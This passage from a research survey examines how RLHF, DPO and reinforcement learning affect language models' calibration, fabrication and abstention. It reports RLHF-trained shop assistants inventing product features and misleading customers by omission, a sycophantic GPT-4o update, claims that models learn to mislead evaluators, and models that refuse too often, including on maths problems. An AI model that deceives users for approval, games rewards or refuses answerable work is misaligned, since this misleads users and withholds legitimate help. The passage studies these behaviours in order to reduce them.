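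The bias was strong enough to override quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the worse of two different answers in about 8% of pairs. When the worse answer had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the figure rose to 59%. A second model, trained with DPO, had the same bias, but weaker. It preferred the confident copies of good answers by 1,780 to 1,205.

It is less clear how much this bias harms a model trained on such rewards. Leng and colleagues report that PPO worsened calibration relative to SFT, but their figures are mixed. Across two models, six tests and two styles of prompt, ECE fell after PPO in 13 of 24 comparisons. One reason is that the models already stated very high confidence before PPO, and PPO often raised their accuracy. On GSM8K with written reasoning, Llama 3 8B went from 54.8% to 73.9% correct, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257.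 Those figures imply an average stated confidence of at least 98% before PPO and over 99% after.

Most of the PPO prompts in that comparison never asked for a confidence score, so the bias had little opportunity to affect training. In another run, the team added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the biased reward model. For Llama 3 8B, ECE ended above the SFT level in 9 of 12 comparisons, up from 3 of 12 in the ordinary run. This increase would be expected if the bias were the cause, but Mistral 7B showed no such pattern.

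The team also retrained the reward models to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With these rewards, ECE was lower than after ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and accuracy was about the same. Overconfidence after reinforcement learning is therefore avoidable and depends heavily on what is rewarded. But AUROC improved in only 13 of the 24 comparisons, so the gain seems to have come more from stating lower confidence in general than from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

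### Restoring calibration afterwards

If training with the next-token loss produces calibration, more of that training should restore calibration in a model that has lost it. Xie and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Qwen3 4B, whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. They gave it additional SFT on their seven tasks and on questions about whether its own answers were correct. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same data with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO.

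| Further training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both measures, so it did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly. GRPO and DPO reduced the ECE slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the higher accuracy. For tasks with free-form answers, the SFT data consisted of the model's own correct solutions. Training on GSM8K's original solutions cut accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

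The extra SFT made a practical difference when the model could look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before the extra SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because so few confidence values lay between those two values. Afterwards, the share ranged from 2% to 84%, and searching on 58% of questions gave the model 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from searching every time.

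All of these tests used the same seven tasks as the training data. They show that a short round of SFT can restore calibration on the kinds of question used in training, but a model calibrated on trivia may still be overconfident about medicine or law.

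## When the reward is human approval: misleading claims after RLHF

RLHF can reward a pleasing but false answer even when the model has the right information, because people usually rate an answer before they can find out whether it is true. Reward models that favour confident wording are one example of this problem.

### The shop assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated online shop in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to the truth. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a language model acts as the sales assistant for a customer choosing among three products. The model's prompt lists eight features of each product, but the customer sees only the prices. The customer insists on one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the assistant which products have it.

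For the main experiment, the team took the cheapest product in each scenario, the one the customer would most like to buy, and wrote three versions of its listing. The required feature was present in one, absent in another and unspecified in the third. A separate language model then read the assistant's replies and recorded what they claimed. These are the percentages of replies claiming that the product had the feature:

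| Feature in the listing | Llama 3 8B, before RLHF | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before RLHF | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The three cases were equally common, so the listing supported 73% of Llama 3 8B's positive claims before RLHF and 39% afterwards. If an assistant always said yes, the listing would support 33% of its claims.

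In one scenario, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Two models had one, at $471 and $566, and the listing for the third, at $377, didn't specify. Before RLHF, the assistant reported all this correctly but mistakenly called the $566 microwave the cheaper of the two. After RLHF, it made up the feature the customer wanted, claiming that all three microwaves had the button, and recommended the one at $377.

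### Belief and statement

Ignorance can't explain these claims, because the listing was in the prompt. To check that the model had still understood it, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of "yes" as its belief. They then computed a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's belief and what it told the customer. An index of 0 means that statements follow beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that the two are unrelated. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. The models now often claimed that a product had the feature even when they gave that a low probability. The team concluded that RLHF had left the models' knowledge of the listing largely intact and made them less committed to reporting it.

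The index can't distinguish indifference to the truth from a lower threshold for answering yes. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it answers yes whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, its answers still depend entirely on its beliefs, but the index rises to 0.48, a bigger increase than the one in the experiment. The table fits a lower threshold at least as well as indifference, since both models still answered yes more often when the feature was present. A customer would hardly notice which of the two had changed the answers, but this pattern suggests that the information is still available to the model and still affects what it tells the customer.

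### Four forms of disregard for truth

The team also had OpenAI's o3-mini label replies for four kinds of misleading language. It did this for the shop, for BullshitEval (2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles) and for a set of political questions. The reported increases after RLHF were:

| Form | Meaning | Shop (%) | BullshitEval (%) | Politics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Persuasive language with no substance | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
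| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the shop assistant's replies now earning the top rating, an increase of 48%. The smaller increases on the other two tests suggest that the behavior spread beyond shopping in a weaker form.

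Paltering did the most harm. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The cheapest one known to have the filter cost $302, and the listing for a $268 one didn't specify the filter type. After RLHF, the assistant recommended the $268 cleaner as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and didn't mention that the $302 one certainly would.

To measure such harm, the team scored each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, a product without the required feature scored −1, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. With the other three forms held constant, paltering lowered the score by 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it. Unverified claims lowered the score by about the same amount before and after, 0.58 and 0.53.

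These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims. When 1,200 people judged a sample of replies, they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The o3-mini labels matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases.

### How far this resembles commercial training

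The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.1 70B gave the training feedback in place of people. Playing the customer, it read conversations with two shops' assistants and chose the more satisfactory service, without seeing the listings. It made about 10,000 such comparisons for the training set. It seems to have been a realistic substitute, since its choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios used to check it, each judged by 30 people.

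The study tested each model immediately before and after preference training, which isolates the effect of that stage. The models had probably already been through some chat training, since their earlier replies read like an assistant's. The setup differs from commercial training, where developers train larger models on many tasks at once and raters can often look things up. The simulated customer could not detect false claims, which were usually better news than the truth. This makes the customer a worse rater than the careless one in the worked example of RLHF, who slightly preferred right answers.

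Developers do sometimes reward immediate satisfaction, though. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) traced sycophancy partly to human preference data, in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

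It is less clear whether RLHF also makes models better at deceiving people who are trying to spot errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does, based on tests in which people had a few minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. But *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025) reviews the code and experiments behind that paper and disputes a significant portion of its findings.

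### Ordinary preference data

The shop was designed so that pleasing the customer would conflict with telling the truth. The conflict is milder in general-purpose preference data, and its effects there are smaller and less consistent.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (*More RLHF, More Trust?*, 2025) trained four small base models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons published by Anthropic. They first used SFT on the preferred answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the result. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. This is probably a relative decline rather than a drop of 25 percentage points, since guessing would score 20% to 25% and the paper elsewhere calls the decrease slight.

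Most of the loss came from SFT, so the study is weak evidence against RLHF itself. The preference data may still be responsible, because the SFT examples were the preferred answers from that data. The rate at which the models agreed with stereotypes about social groups also rose, from under 0.4 to over 0.8, again mainly during SFT. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason but didn't test it.

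Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied further DPO to seven chat models to isolate its effect in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. GPT-4o mini scored the answers for factual accuracy, and the team counted any answer below 5 out of 10 as fabricated. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, DPO raised the fabrication rate in six of the seven models. It rose from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 2.0% to 2.4% for Qwen2 7B, though the second change is only about three answers. On the team's main test, DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two, including Llama 3.2 1B.

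The team then added labels marking each training answer as factual or not. Their method, F-DPO, swaps the preference whenever a false answer was preferred to a true one, and trains the model towards a wider gap in probability between true and false answers. On AlpacaEval it brought Llama 3.2 1B down to 9.0% and Qwen2 7B to 1.4%, both below their starting values. It did worse than ordinary DPO on only one of the seven models.

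The scores need some caution because GPT-4o mini, which gave them, had also labelled the training data. It sometimes judged ethics instead of truth, giving one reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because the reply promoted illegal actions. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions avoid this problem and show the same pattern for the one model tested, Qwen2.5 14B. It scored 50.0% at first, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

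### Longer answers, more errors

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, traced part of the effect to length. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and then applied DPO, with the model itself judging which answers were more helpful. An automatic checker counted the correct and wrong claims in 183 biographies:

| Version | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
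| Base model with sample biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| SFT, then DPO with added factuality pairs | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

Within the team's own training, SFT reduced accuracy the most, as in the experiments on teaching models unfamiliar facts. DPO then made the biographies 22% longer and increased the number of wrong claims by 31%, so length accounts for most of the increase but perhaps not all of it. On a broader set of factual requests, DPO raised the number of wrong claims per answer from 29.0 to 34.6, but the share of correct claims also rose, from 38.6% to 41.6%. Wrong claims increased there because the answers contained more claims overall, which is also the most likely reason InstructGPT fabricates more than its SFT version.

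Automatic judges preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time. A reader who wants detail may accept some extra errors, but a single preference score doesn't show whether the judges noticed them.

### Is the feedback at fault, or the method?

The problem may be the feedback rather than RLHF itself. If raters rewarded pleasing falsehoods, better feedback would have produced a more truthful model. Several of these studies can test this explanation because they changed only the feedback and kept the training method the same.

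The clearest test is in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), which repeated the shop training but told the simulated customer whether the product it had bought met its requirement before it compared the two services. Under PPO, Llama 2 7B's average purchase score was −0.71 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight. Under DPO, the scores were −0.51 and 0.18. The same algorithms therefore produced a harmful or a useful assistant depending on when the customer gave its opinion. The algorithm also mattered, since PPO did significantly more damage than DPO with the same immediate feedback.

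The benefit also appeared with real people. Two hundred participants each shopped with one of two Llama 3 8B assistants trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Right after the conversation, they rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback assistant and 3.69 for the hindsight assistant. Once they knew whether their purchases were suitable, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the immediate-feedback assistant and 23% for the hindsight assistant.

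With hindsight, the customer could still judge the assistant only on what they could see afterwards. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant trained with hindsight said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and never learned about the cheaper one, so this kind of omission would not have lowered the assistant's reward in training.

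Chaduvula's team also ran ordinary DPO after swapping the preferences that favoured a false answer, without changing the loss. On their main test, these were the percentages of fabricated answers:

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, original preferences | DPO, corrected preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 |
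| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 |

Correcting the preferences reduced fabrication in every model and removed nearly all the harm DPO had done. Similarly, in FLAME, adding pairs ranked by a fact-checker brought the share of correct claims in biographies back to the SFT level, and judges liked the answers just as much as those from ordinary DPO.

But training a model to prefer more accurate text doesn't always make its own claims more accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on pairs of biographies. A version of the model that could look up facts wrote the preferred biography in each pair, and the model without lookup wrote the rejected one. The preferred biographies were more accurate on average, with 55.4% of claims correct compared with 39.1%. Yet DPO lowered the model's share of correct claims from 35.7% to 23.5%. When the model wrote both biographies without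 lookup and a fact-checker ranked them, DPO raised the share to 41.6%, compared with 37.9% for a comparable SFT model.

This supports the suspicion that DPO can teach a model to guess when the preferred answers contain facts it doesn't know. One could still call that a fault of the feedback, but only if "feedback" includes choosing which answers to compare as well as judging them.

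## When the reward is a correct answer: guessing, and training to admit ignorance

A developer can base the reward on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct instead of on human approval. The model then gains nothing by telling people what they want to hear, but it can still gain by guessing, because these checks usually give "I don't know" the same score as a false answer.

### Why guessing pays

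Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a mistake costs 3 points, the guess is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8,

and the model does better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues, who also derived the lower bound on fabrication in base models, use this reasoning to explain why fabrication persists after post-training. They proved that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

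The formula for reinforcement learning's ideal result shows roughly how strong the pressure can be. If the model can't tell which of its guesses are right and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of guessing rather than abstaining by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. A model that guessed half the time before training would guess 95% of the time afterward. With the 3-point penalty, it would almost never guess.

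### The tests that developers compete on

Kalai and colleagues argue that public benchmarks create the same pressure, because developers tune their models to do well on them. Suppose two models reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing the answer to each of the other 40. If one answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60, while the other, which always guesses, scores about 72 but gives about 28 false answers.

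Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

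"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding another test of fabrication would not be enough, because a model that abstains more often loses points on nearly every other benchmark. By contrast, a single test can be enough to stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", since dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests.

They propose instead that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A guess then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. Some exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Stating the threshold matters because one model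 can then score best at every threshold by abstaining more when the penalty is larger, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that abstains often scores best under some penalties and one that guesses often scores best under others.

### Objections to stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which depends on the task and the user. They also accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories for a biography with one false detail, or for an answer that hedges or leaves out a doubtful point.

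It is also doubtful that every benchmark should punish failed attempts. Kalai and colleagues want thresholds in SWE-bench, but automatic tests check each repair there, and a failed repair misleads nobody if the tests catch it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, also worries about rewarding guesses at facts, but it considers attempts useful in work such as coding new features, even when they might fail.

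A threshold helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, and some errors don't come from missing knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description, when one fact ruled out the other. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of commercial models. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A model that makes this kind of error may well be confident, and then the instructions wouldn't lead it to abstain.

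The most direct evidence against the proposal comes from an attempt to train a model with it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B, a chat model, on mathematics problems with Kalai's instructions attached, using a random threshold and the matching penalty for each problem. After training, the threshold in the prompt made little difference to how often the model refused. It refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and was often less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The penalties do vary widely, from almost nothing to 99 points at a threshold of 99%. This was a preliminary experiment on one small model, so a larger model or a narrower range of thresholds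 might do better. It also tested thresholds as a training method, whereas Kalai and colleagues proposed them mainly for tests.

Kalai and colleagues base their claim that benchmarks cause fabrication on an argument about incentives, and they ran no experiment to measure the effect. It is easier to test whether right-or-wrong rewards make models fabricate more.

### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The developers' own reports on fabrication conflict. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 fabricated more than the earlier o1, while DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had improved on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions.

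Two studies from May 2025 also reached different conclusions. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models and found that the reasoning models fabricated much more often on three tests. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They say a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question can get stuck, because every attempt scores zero and the update has no direction. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps.

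But only two of the six reasoning models had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled from R1 by SFT, so their results can't show what a right-or-wrong reward does to a model trained with it.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, grouped models by how developers had trained them to reason. They measured the percentage of right answers on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. The table shows seven of their twelve comparisons:

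| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4 32B Base and Z1 32B | 8.4 | 9.0 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo 7B Base and RL-Zero | 4.9 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 15.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5 7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 | 5.9 | 54.5 | 34.4 |
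| RL only | Qwen2.5 32B and DAPO | 9.7 | 5.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| SFT only | Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Distill | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| SFT only | Qwen3 14B Base and Qwen3 14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

All four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning answered more questions correctly on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six results, and SFT alone lowered average accuracy across the two tests for all five models. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces fabrication and that either stage alone increases it.

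Their measure doesn't quite support that wording, because it counts only right answers. If a model switched from wrong answers to "I don't know", it would fabricate less, but its accuracy would stay the same. Some of the large drops may not involve new false beliefs. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

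The comparisons for the full sequence are also the least well controlled. DeepSeek-V3 is itself a chat model, and the Qwen3 32B comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it measures the effect of reasoning rather than training. None of the four comparisons uses the same model immediately before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

In both studies, distillation made models less reliable. Both also compared R1 with V3, but R1 did worse than V3 in Li and Ng's tests and better in Yao's. The most likely reason is that the tests differ. Yao's questions require a model to recall a fact, and extra reasoning can help it do that. Li and Ng's tests include TruthfulQA, whose questions can elicit misconceptions, and a task in which the model judges which of two answers is correct.

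### A neutral score for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each on the same questions with only the reward changed. The ordinary reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The TruthRL reward was the same except that "I don't know" scored 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

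TruthRL uses GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If a group contains only one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both score −1 under the ordinary reward, so neither becomes more probable. If the group also contains a right answer, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less probable. The ordinary reward can therefore discourage abstention but never directly encourage it. Under the TruthRL reward, the "I don't know" in the first group scores 0 against an average of −0.5, so it becomes more probable.

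Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that benchmark and three others. These are average percentages over the four tests, without access to documents:

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
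| SFT, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 62.5 | 15.7 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| RL, TruthRL reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

As Kalai's argument predicts, the right-or-wrong reward made both models almost stop abstaining and give more right answers and more wrong ones. When the models could read retrieved documents, the same reward still nearly eliminated abstention, but Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7% because it could now find more of the answers.

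Training with the TruthRL reward cut wrong answers by more than half in Llama and by almost four fifths in Qwen, compared with the untrained versions. Compared with right-or-wrong training, it left Llama with 5.7 points fewer right answers and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones, or about one right answer lost for every seven or eight wrong answers avoided. Qwen lost one right answer for every six wrong answers avoided. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL-trained Llama abstained 84.5% of the time when it had documents available, while the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong nearly every time.

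These results also bear on Schulman and Goldberg's argument that reinforcement learning teaches abstention better than imitation does. For the SFT version with "I don't know" labels, the team sampled 256 answers to each training question and used that label if none was right. The resulting Llama model abstained about as often as the TruthRL version but gave far fewer right answers (19.9% against 31.0%). It also abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where abstaining made no sense. The TruthRL version abstained on 2.7% of them and solved slightly more than the original model.

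Adding the same labels for unknown questions to the TruthRL reward did not improve results. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as training changed what the model could answer. Both models gave wrong answers slightly more often after RLHF, but this is weak evidence about RLHF in general because it comes from one baseline on small models already trained for chat.

The reward for abstaining controls the balance between answering and abstaining. In a test of Llama with documents, raising this reward from 0 to 0.5 increased abstention from 24.0% to 33.7%. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

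### Checking the answer against web pages

TruthRL needs questions with known short answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, designed a reward that also works for long replies. For each training request, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. A second language model compares the whole reply with relevant passages from those pages. The reward is 0 if this second model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

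"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. A model trained only to maximize the reward could abstain every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. Ideally, training multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same and only wrong answers become rarer. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model got high rewards with very short, uninformative replies.

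They trained two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that had already finished their normal post-training. The results for the larger model on two sets of short questions, PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and GPQA, were:

| Test | Wrong, before (%) | Wrong, after (%) | Abstained, after (%) | Share of attempts right, before (%) | Share of attempts right, after (%) |
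|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71.2 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 22.3 | 40.2 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 49.4 | 60.9 |

These figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% of all PopQA questions to 18%, and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. The model had not lost the knowledge, because when the prompt told it to answer every question, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training. The 4-billion-parameter model improved less, and its average rate of wrong answers fell from 68.7% to 41.9%.

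The larger model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of what it left out was false. Judges of general answer quality rated its replies about as highly as before.

Two other rewards worked less well on the same model. One gave partial credit based on the share of claims that a fact-checker could support. It reduced fabrication in long replies nearly as much, but the model's AlpacaEval score for answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2 because the model turned to vague statements that were hard to get wrong. The other reward was a language model's rating of overall quality, which is closer to a preference reward. It increased the share of false claims in long replies from 61.9% to 65.4%.

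The all-or-nothing reward does not penalize an invented detail if none of the collected pages discusses it, because the checker looks only for contradictions. This is most likely to happen with obscure subjects, where models fabricate most. Chen and colleagues dropped training requests with fewer than three usable pages, which reduces the problem in training but also removes some of the obscure subjects.

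### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A fixed reward sets one acceptable level of risk. After stated thresholds failed in training, Wu and colleagues tried to let the user choose that level. Their model gives each answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, and the software withholds any answer whose confidence is below it.

To find a reward for p, they averaged the penalty scheme over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

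reward = c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is 30%, the average reward works out at 0.6p − p². That is 0.09 when the model states 30%, zero when it states 0%, and −0.27 when it states 90%. An honest figure always earns the most. Because the best achievable reward is the square of the chance of being right, the model also still gains from getting more answers right.

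They trained Qwen3 4B with this reward on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The table compares it with the original model and with a version trained on an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE. The last column gives the percentage of answers that were either right and shown or wrong and withheld at a 50% threshold.

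| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 0.632 | 0.715 | 33.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1 | 0.560 | 0.786 | 38.8 |
| Confidence reward | 39.5 | 0.177 | 0.902 | 78.2 |

The confidence reward did not reduce accuracy when the model had to answer everything. Averaged over all thresholds, withholding doubtful answers raised the ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.1 after ordinary training. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which was simply asked to state its confidence, the factor was 1.2, though it solved far more of the problems. The user's threshold determines how many questions go unanswered. At 100%, the model gives no wrong answers, but it also withholds every right answer it isn't completely certain about.

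The improvement partly carried over from the mathematics used in training to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704 and the calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu and colleagues call calibration a skill that transfers between subjects, but the transfer was far from complete. The model got only 5.8% of these questions right, and its calibration error implies that it still stated a confidence of roughly 50% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar calibration error, but this reflects Gemini's overconfidence more than the small model's progress.

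All three methods reduce wrong answers without requiring the developer to know in advance which facts the model lacks. The experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the same rewards would affect a much larger model. They also don't show how well the effect would survive further training for other purposes.

### Fabrication rates in current models

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark it launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Like the TruthRL reward, the main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

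According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, the benchmark also has a separate "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The rate can change quickly between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the September figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones.

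A model can have a high rate without giving many false answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest main score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of all questions. But the rate is calculated only over the 21% it didn't get right, and 12 out of 21 is about 57%. A model that knows much less can have a low rate by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8%, one of the lowest.

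A model with a low rate can still refuse the wrong questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 16 models answer the questions they had first refused, then estimated how closely each model's chance of refusing a question tracked its chance of getting it wrong. Refusals often didn't reliably indicate what a model didn't know. Telling a model to be more cautious changed how often it refused much more than how well it chose which questions to refuse. A model's family predicted this ability better than its size did.

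That suggests developers' choices of data and training matter, but the spread from 4% for the two Gemini models to about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't show that RLHF is the cause. The models differ in pretraining, size, post-training and default instructions, and their developers may have rewarded abstention at any of several stages.

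## How a chat model decides internally whether to answer

Kang's trivia experiment showed that a model can have a usable signal of which facts it hasn't learned. Researchers have looked for that signal in the numbers the model computes before it produces the first word of its reply.

### Known and unknown names

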